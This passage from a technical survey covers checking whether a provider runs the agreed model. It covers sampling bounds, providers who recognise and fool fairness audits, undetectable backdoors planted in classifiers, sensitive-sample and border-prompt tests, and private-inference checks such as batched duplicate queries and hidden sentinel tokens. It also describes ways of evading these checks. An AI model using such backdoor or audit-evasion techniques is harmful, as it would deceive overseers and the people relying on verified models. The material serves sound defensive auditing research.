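| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |

After n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that e, the fraction of inputs the model answers wrongly, is below about 3/n, not that it is zero. For example, a model that has passed 10,000 tests may still give the wrong answer to three inputs in 10,000.

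### Rare inputs that matter

The fraction e describes the tester's inputs, which may differ from the inputs the model receives in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car. Snow may be rare in the test data but present on almost every trip for someone who lives in a snowy region.

Srivastava proves a lower bound for this situation. Let d be the fraction of dangerous inputs in use and L the extra loss the unsafe model causes on them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any method that estimates the risk from n random tests has an average error of at least

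(d · L / 4)(1 − e)ⁿ

either for a safe model or for an unsafe one that behaves identically on all other inputs. For a driver who meets only snow and a model that always fails in it, d and L are both 1. With e = 0.001 and 1,000 tests, the error is at least 0.09, or nine percentage points of risk.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case. If the owner has placed the altered inputs unpredictably, each new query finds one with probability e, so n queries find one with probability at most n · e.

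A tester who knows which inputs to check needs far fewer queries. Suppose a substitute model misreads one in ten scans from patients with a disease that affects one patient in 10,000. A 95% chance of exposing the substitute requires about 300,000 randomly chosen scans, but only 29 scans from patients with the disease. Targeted testing works only for groups the tester has thought of. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), query-only audits missed a model's hidden loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it served, and did only modestly better when they knew.

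### Audits that the owner can recognise

The sampling bound assumes that the owner treats tests like any other input. An owner who can recognise tests can answer them with the agreed model and all other queries with the substitute, and then no number of tests will reveal the substitution. Most providers can see every query, and auditors often have to announce themselves in advance.

Fairness audits typically compare how often a model makes a favourable decision in two groups. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group. The provider needs to change only two answers to hide one percentage point of disparity.

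Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a provider who knows what an auditor considers plausible can always appear both fair and honest to an auditor who looks for implausible answers. The provider only has to take its answers from a fair model that the auditor would consider plausible. The researchers recommend checking the answers against labelled data that the provider does not know the auditor has, which limits how much unfairness the provider can hide.

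A provider can also pass the audit honestly and change the model afterwards. If it knows which people the auditor checked, it can keep their results the same and alter everyone else's. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) gives a lower bound on the unfairness this allows. The provider can widen the gap between the groups by at least (N − B)/s, where N is the number of decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of people audited, and s is the size of the larger group. For example, if there are two groups of 1,000 people and the model approves half of each, the provider could approve the 500 rejected people in one group and reject the 500 approved people in the other, so N is 1,000. Even if the auditor picks the best 200 people to check, the provider can raise the gap from 0 to 80 percentage points. The bound assumes a model flexible enough to produce any pattern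 of decisions.

### What private inference changes

Private inference hides the client's input, so the owner cannot recognise a test by its content or learn which answers it would have to preserve after an audit. Malicious security stops the owner from choosing weights to suit the test. If the tests resemble real queries, an owner who gives wrong answers on a fraction e of real queries runs the same risk of giving a wrong answer on each test, so the sampling bound holds again.

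Godinot and colleagues estimate the gain from a less demanding way of hiding the questions. The provider labels a large set of cases, and the auditor retrieves the answers to a secret selection of them, including a few control questions whose true answers it obtained elsewhere. In one calculation using reoffending data, a provider wants to hide half of a racial disparity. If it knows which cases the auditor selected, it changes 39 of 1,389 answers. If it does not, it has to change 156 of 2,778 to have an 80% chance of passing. This doubles the share of altered answers and, with 50 control questions, raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. Hiding the selection helps much less when one group is small. In a dataset of hateful posts where the smaller group made up 8%, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

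Godinot and colleagues describe private inference on a committed model as a stronger alternative, because the auditor would not have to agree with the provider on a list of cases. They think it takes too much computation for most audits today.

The owner can still reserve the agreed model for a regulator's sessions, so tests should come from ordinary accounts and arrive at ordinary times. The owner can also switch models at random between sessions. Suppose it uses a substitute model in one session out of ten, and the substitute's output differs from the agreed model's on 20% of inputs. A client that runs 149 tests in one session has about a 10% chance of catching the owner. Running one test in each of 149 sessions raises the chance to 95%.

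The owner's remaining option is to enter weights that behave differently only on certain inputs. The owner does not need to see the inputs, because the model responds to them inside the computation.

### How far a public architecture helps

A maliciously secure protocol forces the owner to use the agreed architecture, which makes testing conclusive for a very small model. If the agreed model is linear with two weights, the client can ask for predictions on (1, 0) and (0, 1). The answers, say 3 and −2, are the weights themselves, so no other model can pass if both predictions use the same entered weights. A linear model with 62 weights needs 62 linearly independent queries with exact numerical answers.

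The same queries also let the client copy the model. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret would have to limit the number of queries or round the answers, and both weaken the tests.

Larger models leave the owner much more freedom to manipulate answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer et al., 2024) studies auditors who know the type of model but not its parameters. If models of that type can fit any pattern of answers, an auditor learns nothing about the other answers from any one answer, and no choice of questions beats random sampling. In the paper's experiments on larger datasets, linear models left little room for manipulation, while some tree-based models left nearly as much as the measure allows. On a dataset of only 395 students, even linear models were flexible enough to be hard to audit. Knowing the architecture therefore helps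 an auditor check a simple credit-scoring model but hardly helps with a large neural network.

### Backdoors that no query can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect through queries alone. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

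The assumption is mild, because anyone who trusts the cryptographic checks already accepts it for hash commitments and digital signatures. The theorem holds even if testers choose their queries cleverly and can query the original model for comparison. An owner could therefore replace the agreed model with a backdoored copy and pass every feasible behavioural test. A commitment check would catch the swap because the weights differ.

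Such a backdoor does not affect ordinary inputs. It becomes dangerous when someone else supplies the client's input. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a loan applicant who has paid for the secret changes the last digits of the requested amount, and the bank's classifier approves the loan.

Inspecting the weights may not be enough either. The same paper proves that, if certain lattice problems are hard, certain simple networks can contain backdoors that even someone who sees all the weights cannot detect. A regulator could therefore sign a commitment to a backdoored model in good faith.

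*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later narrowed the threat from attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. A defender who has the weights and enough labelled examples of triggers can reconstruct the rule that activates such a backdoor, because the attacker's training procedure also works for the defender. This does not help against an owner who sets the weights directly, and it does not help a client who can only query the model.

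A client can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with queries alone when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answers are a linear function of the input, modulo 101, and the client wants the prediction for (4, 1) but suspects that the model gives a wrong answer there. The client picks a random input, say (50, 7), and asks for the predictions on (50, 7) and on the difference, (−46, −6). It then adds the two answers, 35 and 76, to get 10 modulo 101 as the prediction for (4, 1). Each query on its own is a random input, so a model that is wrong on a fraction e of inputs spoils the result with probability at most 2e. Few real tasks have correct answers with this kind of structure.

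Adding random noise to the input can also disable a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to withstand it.

### What tests do better than commitments

Behavioural tests don't require the owner's cooperation, because they look like ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to send natural prompts, each only once, so that a provider has no obvious pattern to detect.

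Tests also need few questions when the substitute is very different. Fourteen questions give a 95% chance of catching a model that differs on a fifth of inputs, however many weights it has. By contrast, the number of AND gates needed to check a hash commitment grows with the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit of commercial language models that takes 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes on a GPU.

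Both audits are efficient because the tester can compare the answers with those from its own copy of the claimed model. The tester cannot run such a copy if the weights are secret. A regulator that has seen the model could instead supply test questions with signed answers, as long as the owner does not learn which questions they are.

The comparison must also tolerate differences that arise even when the provider runs the right model. *API-TAIL* points out that honest providers use different sampling settings, repetition penalties and default instructions, which all change the text. Its test allows for these differences, and one close substitute went almost undetected. Private inference adds rounding and approximations, so a client that demands exact agreement with an ordinary copy of the model would accuse honest owners. But any tolerance also lets through a substitute whose answers stay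 within it.

Finally, tests can expose a bad model even when the owner runs the model they committed to. The skin-cancer detector that treated rulers as a sign of melanoma would match its commitment at every prediction, but testing it on a few dozen photographs of harmless moles beside rulers would reveal the flaw.

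## Experiments with altered models and mixed-in test queries

The number of test queries a client needs depends on how often the substitute model's answers differ from the agreed model's. That rate depends on what the owner changes, so it can only be determined by experiment. Researchers have altered real models in several ways, the smallest being a change to one weight.

### Changing one weight

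Agrawal and colleagues trained classifiers to judge credit risk (on the Credit dataset), predict parole violations (COMPAS) and infer income (Adult). For each task they trained one model without constraints and one with a fairness constraint. To simulate a cheating owner, they tried changing each weight of the fair model in turn, leaving the others alone, and kept the single change that raised accuracy the most.

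Their fairness criterion compares people who have the same true outcome but belong to different groups. The disadvantaged group's average prediction must be higher than the privileged group's by at least a threshold τ:

E[Ŷ | A = 0, Y = y] − E[Ŷ | A = 1, Y = y] ≥ τ, for y = 0 and y = 1.

Here Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true outcome, and A is 0 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the privileged group. The average odds difference in the table summarises this gap. A positive value favours the disadvantaged group, and zero means parity.

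| Model | Credit: accuracy | Credit: odds difference | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: odds difference | Adult: accuracy | Adult: odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 69.3% | −0.341 | 67.6% | −0.181 | 80.4% | −0.270 |
| Fair | 62.7% | 0.359 | 55.9% | 0.369 | 75.8% | 0.261 |
| Fair, with one weight changed | 64.3% | 0.122 | 65.0% | 0.073 | 78.8% | 0.111 |

On COMPAS, the fairness constraint lowered accuracy by 11.7 percentage points, and changing one weight restored 9.1 of them. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a protocol must ensure that the model does not change at all, so the work of checking must grow with the size of the model. They reject shortcuts such as a short series of tests.

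The experiment shows that a tiny edit can void a certificate. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, all three fair models pass and all three changed models fail. It is less clear that the changed models are unfair, because they are closer to parity than the models they replace and the remaining gap still favours the disadvantaged group. If the regulator instead allowed a gap of up to 0.15 in either direction, the changed models would pass and the "fair" ones would fail.

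The experiment also does not show that tests would miss the change. Accuracy on COMPAS cannot rise by 9.1 points unless at least 9.1% of the predictions change, so by the sampling bound, 32 random test cases give a 95% chance of exposing the swap. The same reasoning gives 99 cases for Adult and 186 for Credit. These counts assume that a regulator signs the test answers and that the owner cannot recognise the tests.

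A more careful owner would look for a change that benefits them and that the expected tests miss. Agrawal and colleagues searched only for accuracy, so they did not measure how much such an owner could gain. Their lower bound on AND gates proves that a hash with too few gates misses some change to the model, but that change may be worthless to the owner. The argument for binding every weight is that nobody can list in advance which changes are harmless.

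### Inputs that expose small changes

A tester can also choose inputs on which small changes to the model have large effects. Suppose a client of the two-weight model sees only whether the prediction is positive. On the input (4, 1), the agreed weights (3, −2) give 10 and the substitute weights (3, −1) give 11, so the client sees a positive prediction either way. On (4, 10), the agreed weights give −8 and the substitute weights give 2, so the client can detect the substitution.

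He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, automated this search for neural networks. In their setting, a customer uploads its own model to a cloud provider and keeps a copy. The customer uses the copy to measure how strongly each output fᵢ reacts to small changes in the weights W, and adds up the squares:

S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖².

For the two-weight model, S is the sum of the squares of the two inputs, which is 17 for (4, 1) and 116 for (4, 10). For an image classifier, the method starts from an ordinary photograph and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase S. It stops before the picture differs noticeably from the original, so that the provider does not recognise it as a test. The customer records the model's correct answers to a few such "sensitive samples" and later compares them with the provider's answers.

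One sample is often not enough, because changing the weights leading out of a ReLU neuron has no effect on the answer when that neuron outputs zero. He and colleagues therefore generate 100 candidates and select a few that together activate as many neurons as possible.

The experiments tested the method on four kinds of tampering, with the provider returning only the most likely label. The table gives the share of trials in which at least one answer changed.

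| Change to the model | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face recogniser | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as "speed limit 100" | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Weights rounded from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 99.1% |

Tests with two ordinary photographs detected the first stop-sign attack in only 10.6% of trials. In another experiment, He and colleagues added random noise to some of the weights of a one-layer face recogniser. They detected more than 95% of the changes when 1% of the weights were altered.

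Agrawal and colleagues object that sensitive samples do not guarantee that the whole model is unchanged, so a change like theirs could go undetected. They are right in principle. In *VerIDeep*, ten samples selected for the face recogniser activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons in one layer, so an owner could change any of the weights leading out of the other 800 without altering any of the ten answers. But Agrawal and colleagues did not test the method on their altered models. The most profitable single change on COMPAS altered at least one in eleven predictions, and sensitive samples might well have caught it.

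The method has other limits in private inference. Someone who holds the agreed weights has to generate the samples, so the client depends on a regulator when the weights are secret. He and colleagues report no false alarms, which they attribute to an ordinary classifier giving the same answer every time. Rounding and approximations in private inference could cause false alarms, especially on an input designed to react to small changes, so the regulator would have to compute the reference answers with the same number format and approximations as the protocol.

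### Test inputs that the provider recognises

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) retested sensitive samples on larger image classifiers. The study combined three architectures (ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16) with three datasets and made 30 altered versions of each of the nine resulting models. The alterations included backdoors, flipped bits, retraining of the last layer and coarser rounding. On average, an alteration changed the model's label for a sensitive sample in 13% of cases and for an ordinary image in 7%. This advantage over ordinary images is much smaller than the 2018 results suggest, though the two studies used different alterations. The best of the newer methods searches for inputs close to the boundary between several classes, and the labels of those inputs changed in 49% of cases.

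Hoque and colleagues then trained detectors to recognise the test inputs. A provider that knew the method in use identified 99.8% of the sensitive samples and mistook 0.1% of ordinary images for tests. If it answered the recognised tests with the original model, a tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels would need about 151,400 sensitive samples, compared with 221 ordinary images.

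Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Let Δ be the difference between the rates at which test inputs and ordinary inputs change their labels when the model is altered. Hoque and colleagues prove that a provider can tell the two kinds apart with an average accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2 by comparing the original model's answer with an altered model's and treating any disagreement as a sign of a test. For sensitive samples, Δ is about 0.06, which guarantees only 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors did far better because the search for sensitive inputs leaves other traces in those inputs. Attempts to remove the traces also removed most of the sensitivity. The researchers' own stealthier test inputs changed labels in 7.2% of cases, almost the same rate as ordinary images.

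These results assume that the provider can read the queries, which private inference prevents. The owner could try to build the detector into the weights it enters, but the detector, the original model and the altered one would all have to fit within the agreed architecture. Sensitive samples may therefore work better in private inference than in the ordinary cloud services for which He and colleagues designed them. If tests are sent in a separate session, their timing or account can still reveal them.

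### Mixing tests with real queries

*Fusion* avoids separate test sessions by putting labelled examples in the same batch as the client's real queries. The owner runs the model on its own server and takes part in a two-party protocol with the client. The procedure has four steps:

1. The client takes R real queries and makes B copies of each. It adds T public examples whose correct labels it knows, such as published X-rays with a diagnosis, and shuffles everything.
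2. The client and the server run private inference on all RB + T inputs. Only the client sees the results.
3. The client calculates the model's accuracy on the public examples and rejects the whole batch if it is below an agreed threshold.
4. The client compares the copies of each real query and rejects the batch if any of them disagree.

To falsify the answer to one query, a server has to change the answers to all copies of that query in the same way and leave all other answers unchanged. Since the inputs are hidden, it has to guess where the copies are. A batch with two copies of each of two real queries, plus two public examples, has six inputs. Only two of the 15 possible pairs are copies of the same query, so the server succeeds with probability 2/15.

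In general, a server that falsifies i queries escapes detection with probability

C(R, i) / C(RB + T, iB),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If T is at least B, this probability is never more than R / C(RB + T, B). For 512 queries, five copies and 100 public examples, the batch has 2,660 inputs, and the bound is 512 divided by about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. This is less than one in two trillion.

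#### What the two checks guarantee

The formula applies to a server that treats some inputs differently from others. A server that runs the same poor model on the whole batch passes the consistency check, because all copies of a query get the same answer. Only the accuracy check can expose it, and 100 examples give a rough estimate of accuracy. In the experiments, the measured accuracy varied by about two percentage points around the true value.

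Suppose the owner promises 95% accuracy and the client sets the threshold at 95%. An honest owner whose model is exactly that accurate fails 38% of the time. If the client lowers the threshold to 90%, the honest owner fails only about 1% of the time, but a substitute model with 90% accuracy passes 58% of the time. More public examples would help the test distinguish the two models, but would require more computation.

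Passing the check is therefore evidence that the model has roughly the claimed accuracy and answers consistently within the batch, but it does not show which model was run. The altered COMPAS model, for example, is 9.1 points more accurate than the certified one, so it would pass an accuracy check more easily. An owner could also train a low-compute model on the public examples, and it would score well on them but badly on the client's queries.

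Both problems shrink if a regulator supplies fresh test inputs with the agreed model's signed answers instead of labels. The client then checks whether the outputs match that model's answers. With a hundred such inputs, the client would detect the COMPAS change with at least 99.99% probability and the Credit change with at least 80%. The sampling bound still applies, so a substitute model that differs only on rare inputs would usually pass.

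#### Cost

The client has to run the copies and the tests as well as its real queries. The overhead per query is smaller in large batches, because each query needs fewer copies and the public examples are spread over more queries. *Fusion* gives these figures for ResNet50, an image classifier, over a simulated long-distance network. Each row uses 100 public examples and keeps the chance that cheating goes undetected below 2⁻⁴⁰.

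| Real queries | Copies of each | Inputs run per real query | Communication per real query | Time per real query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 20.5 | 39.9 GiB | 34.2 minutes |
| 32 | 7 | 10.1 | 19.7 GiB | 16.9 minutes |
| 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 13.2 GiB | 11.3 minutes |
| 512 | 5 | 5.2 | 10.1 GiB | 8.7 minutes |

These figures are averages over the batch, and the client cannot trust any answer until it has checked them all. At the rates in the last row, 512 queries take about three days and 5.6 TB of traffic. The scheme could suit a hospital analysing its archive of scans, but not a patient with one scan.

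On a four-layer speech classifier with 1,845 queries, the scheme took 0.72 minutes, compared with 34.6 for LevioSA, an earlier protocol with malicious security, and sent 31 times less data. On ResNet50 with 512 queries, it was even 1.18 times faster than CrypTFlow2, which assumes a semi-honest server, although it took 1.3 times as long on a fast local network. Much of this speed comes from Cheetah, the efficient semi-honest protocol that the scheme uses for inference. The checks multiply the work by 5.2 compared with running Cheetah alone.

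#### A server that deviates and still answers correctly

Because the underlying protocol is only semi-honest, a malicious server can steal the client's data and still pass both checks. Chen and colleagues describe such an attack on protocols in which the server builds the garbled circuits. In a non-linear layer, the circuit should compute f(x) − r, where r is a random number that only the client knows, so that the result reveals nothing to the server. The server instead builds a circuit that ignores r and gives it f(x). It can then compute the rest of the network in plaintext. In the last layer, it enters zeros for the weights and adds the correct answer to its own share, so the client reconstructs the right prediction and has no reason to suspect an attack. Chen and colleagues describe a similar attack on Cheetah and CrypTFlow2, which use a different technique in non-linear layers.

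The loss of privacy also breaks the escape formula's assumption that the server cannot tell the inputs apart. A server that sees the intermediate values can recognise copies of a query, because identical inputs produce identical values, and then falsify every copy. The security proof in *Fusion* does not rule this out, because it relies on the underlying protocol's privacy against servers that follow the rules.

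Running the scheme on a maliciously secure protocol would remove this vulnerability, but the scheme would lose most of its speed. If the protocol also kept the weights fixed for the whole batch, as Conan does, the client could drop the copies and run 612 inputs instead of 2,660 for 512 queries.

### From small classifiers to language models

The sampling arithmetic applies to models of any size because it depends only on how many answers change, but the rates at which answers change cannot be extrapolated from small models to large ones. One weight is a substantial part of a small credit-scoring model, so the COMPAS result cannot be used to predict the effect of changing one weight among seven billion.

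Language models also need different tests, since they produce text and often choose words at random. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a counterpart to sensitive samples. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal probability.

These inputs are so sensitive because of the temperature T, the setting that controls randomness. The odds between two tokens with scores z₁ and z₂ are exp((z₁ − z₂)/T) to 1, so tokens with tied scores are equally likely. At a temperature of 0.001, a change to the model that raises one of the tied scores by 0.01 makes the odds about 22,000 to 1, and the other token almost never appears. If one token had already been ahead by a full point, the same change would have had no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches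 zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect on a tied input and practically undetectable on an untied one.

The tester can find such prompts without the weights by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services in the study, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method matched the best techniques that use the model's token probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only text.

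However, Chauvin and colleagues detect whether a model has changed since an earlier session, not whether it is the agreed one, so they would miss an owner who had used the substitute from the start. A regulator could address this by publishing border inputs for the certified model with the expected answers, though rounding in private inference might break the ties.

Substitutions that save a provider a lot of money are easier to catch. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses factual questions at the edge of what a model knows, where even its wrong answers tend to repeat. Across 16 commercial services, the test detected all 155 substitutions that would make economic sense for a provider and flagged none of 16 unchanged models. Sixteen controls are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. In simulations where the provider sent only 15% of requests to the substitute, the test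 still detected the substitution 95% of the time. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the tester has recorded reference answers.

Subtle changes are harder to detect. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that Cai and colleagues tried statistical tests of a model's outputs against adversarial providers and found them unreliable when the substitute was close to the original. The two findings are compatible because a model that needs much less computation usually encodes different knowledge, while a lightly retrained or more coarsely rounded one may not.

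Researchers disagree more about whether providers can recognise test prompts than about how accurate the tests are. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) criticises specially optimised prompts because a provider can recognise them and treat them differently. It instead compares the distribution of one-word answers to everyday questions. Private inference would hide both kinds of prompt from the provider, so a client could use whichever kind detects a substituted model with fewer queries.

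The number of queries matters much more in secure multi-party computation than in an ordinary commercial service. Chen and colleagues cite a semi-honest protocol from 2025 that takes 13.87 minutes and 5.64 GB to generate one token with LLaMA-7B from an eight-token prompt. Copying and mixing queries in batches of 512, as *Fusion* does, would raise this to about 72 minutes and 29 GB per token. All copies of a query would also have to use the same random choices, or an honest server would fail the consistency check.

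## Experiments with hidden check tokens in private language-model inference

*Fusion* runs every query several times, which multiplies the already heavy workload of private inference. Language models allow a smaller test because, at every position of the prompt, they give each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A client can therefore hide a few test tokens inside a real prompt and get the test results and the reply from the same run. Pal and colleagues designed two protocols around this idea. Both assume that the weights are public and that the client lacks the hardware to run the model.

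### Hiding test tokens in a prompt

Protocol 1 has five steps:

1. A trusted party runs the agreed model on many short sequences of random tokens and publishes the logits. This collection is the cache.
2. The client picks one sequence from the cache at random, for example one of three tokens, and inserts its tokens at random positions in the prompt. Pal and colleagues call these sentinel tokens.
3. The client sends the servers the mixed prompt and an attention mask, both encrypted or secret-shared.
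4. The servers run the model and return the logits for every position in a form that only the client can read.
5. The client compares the logits at the sentinel positions with the cache and rejects the result if they differ by more than a threshold.

An attention mask is a grid of ones and zeros that controls which tokens can influence which others. Normally, each token can influence itself and all later tokens. The sentinels would then affect the reply, and the prompt would change the sentinels' logits so that they no longer matched the cache. The client's mask therefore stops the sentinels and the prompt tokens from influencing each other. Suppose the prompt is "Is it safe" and the client inserts two sentinels, s₁ and s₂. In each row of the mask, a 1 marks a token that can influence the token on the left.

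| | Is | s₁ | it | s₂ | safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **s₁** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **it** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **s₂** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **safe** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The word "safe" attends to "Is", "it" and itself, as it would without the sentinels, while s₂ attends only to s₁ and itself. In effect, the servers run two separate prompts at once without knowing which tokens belong to which prompt.

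The check adds little overhead to private inference. Three sentinels lengthen a 128-token prompt by 2.3%. Sending the mixed prompt, the mask and the position numbers takes about 70 kB by Pal and colleagues' formula, which leaves out the work of applying a secret mask inside the computation.

A language model runs once for each token of the reply, and the client needs new sentinel positions for each run. If the sentinels stayed in place, the servers would know that no later position contained one. The client can choose all the positions in advance and check all the logits at the end, so it does not have to take part in every step.

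### How distinctive the logits are

Pal and colleagues tested whether logits identify a model, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the logits for 50,000 random three-token sequences per model. They measured the distance between two runs by summing the absolute differences between all their logits. The first row of the table gives the largest distance they found between honest runs, and the other rows give the smallest distance for each kind of change.

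| What differs between the runs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the batch size on the GPU | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| One step of fine-tuning on one text | 471 | 1,090 |
| Weight matrices simplified from rank 2,048 to 2,047 | 833 | 7,223 |
| The token sequence | 2,909 | 68,326 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| The model, within the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

The smallest distance for a changed model, 471, is 43 times the largest distance for an honest run. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold between 15 and 20. With a threshold in that range, sentinels would detect lightly retrained models, which tests based only on a model's output text often miss.

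The experiments did not include model changes designed to escape detection. Sentinels test the model on only three random tokens at a time, so a change that affects the output only in long texts or after a trigger phrase could leave the sentinels' logits almost the same.

### Whether the threshold works under MPC

Pal and colleagues measured the honest distances by repeating ordinary GPU runs with different batch sizes. These runs vary because floating-point results depend on the software routine, the batch shape and the order of additions (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). *DiFR* cites a test in which 1,000 runs of Qwen-3-235B on the same prompt produced 80 different texts, even though the model always output the highest-scoring token.

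MPC causes further differences, because most protocols use fixed-point arithmetic and approximate the non-linear functions. Pal and colleagues report no fingerprint distances under MPC, but the design of SIGMA, the two-party system they used for their timings, allows an estimate. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) stores numbers with 12 binary digits after the point. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the logits for three sentinels are about 385,000 numbers. A threshold of 20 allows an average error of only 0.00005 per number. Rounding down to 12 binary digits causes an average error of 0.00012, or about 47 in total. An honest run would therefore fail the check even if every earlier step were exact.

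The earlier steps are not exact either. To normalise each layer's values, SIGMA looks up reciprocal square roots in a table that keeps only seven binary digits of the input's leading part, so the result can be off by up to 0.4%. An error of 0.1% in the last normalisation changes every logit by 0.1%. If the logits have an average size of 2, this error produces a total distance of about 770, more than the 471 for a step of fine-tuning. A threshold high enough for honest SIGMA runs might still catch 8-bit rounding, but it would miss light fine-tuning.

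These errors hardly affect the model's answers. On a next-word prediction test, Llama-2-7B scored 69.92% under SIGMA and 70.17% in ordinary software. But a system can preserve accuracy this well and still fail a threshold of 20.

The trusted party could solve the problem by computing the cache in the same fixed-point arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues report that their software gives identical bits whether it runs a model securely or in the clear. Honest servers would then match the cache exactly, as long as masked positions contribute exactly zero, and the client could reject any difference. The cache for Llama 3.2 would also shrink from about 77 GB (50,000 entries at four bytes per logit) to 1.6 MB, because exact matching needs only a 32-byte hash of each entry.

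The agreed model would then be the fixed-point version, which may behave differently from the original. Solberg takes this approach in a proof system that defines the whole model in integer arithmetic. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

Some MPC systems cannot reproduce cached results exactly. Pal and colleagues' published code for protocol 1 uses CrypTen, in which each server rounds by dropping the last digits of its own share. In decimal, for example, 27 can be split into shares of 18 and 9 or 20 and 7. Dropping the last digit of each share gives 1 + 0 = 1 for the first split and 2 + 0 = 2 for the second. Because the result depends on the random shares, honest runs differ, and the client needs a threshold for acceptable differences, measured on that system.

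### Guessing and skipping positions

A dishonest provider could guess which sequence the client picked and return that sequence's logits from the public cache. With 50,000 sequences, the guess has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right.

Guessing where the sentinels are is often easier. Secret sharing hides the value of each token but not the order of the positions, so the servers can run the agreed model on selected positions and return anything they like for the rest. For a prompt of N tokens with K sentinels, the probability of guessing all the sentinel positions is

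1 / C(N + K, K).

With 14 prompt tokens and three sentinels, the probability is 1 in 680. Pal and colleagues put it below 1 in 1,000 for this case, but that requires at least 17 prompt tokens. With 100 prompt tokens and three sentinels, the probability is 1 in 176,851.

The servers can also process all positions except one. They pass if the skipped position does not hold a sentinel, which has probability N/(N + K), or 82% for the 14-token prompt and 97.7% for a 128-token prompt. Servers that skip more positions are more likely to be caught, and those that skip about half of the 131 positions pass only 12% of the time. The chance of being caught also grows over a long reply.

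Pal and colleagues note that skipping one position saves the provider very little computation, so a provider has little financial reason to do it but might still do it to change the answer. The next token depends on the logits at the last prompt token, which is the last position overall unless a sentinel follows it. A server that tampers only with the last position therefore escapes detection 97.7% of the time with a 128-token prompt. To catch a single altered position with 99% probability, the client would need 99 sentinels for every prompt token. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against using protocol 1 on its own with MPC.

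### Adding secret noise to every token

Protocol 2 also tests the positions between the sentinels. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The client picks a secret noise value from a fixed set and uses a small trained layer to blend it into the prompt's embeddings. The servers run the model and return the hidden states, the numbers from which the model computes its logits. A second trained layer predicts the noise value from the hidden state at each position. The client accepts the result only if every prediction is right and the sentinels match the cache. With 100 possible values, a server that skips a position and returns unrelated numbers has at most a 1% chance of passing.

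Pal and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B. The second layer recovered the noise with about 99% accuracy, and the model's average prediction error on ordinary text did not increase. Individual replies may still differ from the agreed model's because the noise changes the input.

An accuracy of 99% per position may be too low for a whole prompt. If errors at different positions were independent, an honest provider would fail on a 128-token prompt with probability

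1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%.

Pal and colleagues give the general formula but do not calculate the result for a full prompt. They acknowledge that the protocol sometimes rejects honest providers and accepts dishonest ones. In their experiments, they used the same noise value at every position of a text, so the errors probably tend to occur together, and the true rate of false rejections could be far below 72%, though not below 1%.

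If the client allowed five wrong predictions, independent errors would cause a false rejection only about 0.2% of the time. But a server that spoiled the noise at one position would then pass the noise check about 99% of the time, which would bring back the attack that protocol 2 is meant to stop.

Pal and colleagues say that repeating the same noise value does not affect security, but their 1% bound depends on a server having to guess the value. Two dishonest servers could instead copy their shares of the hidden state from a neighbouring position to the one they skipped. The client would then find the right noise at the skipped position, unless one of the two positions held a sentinel.

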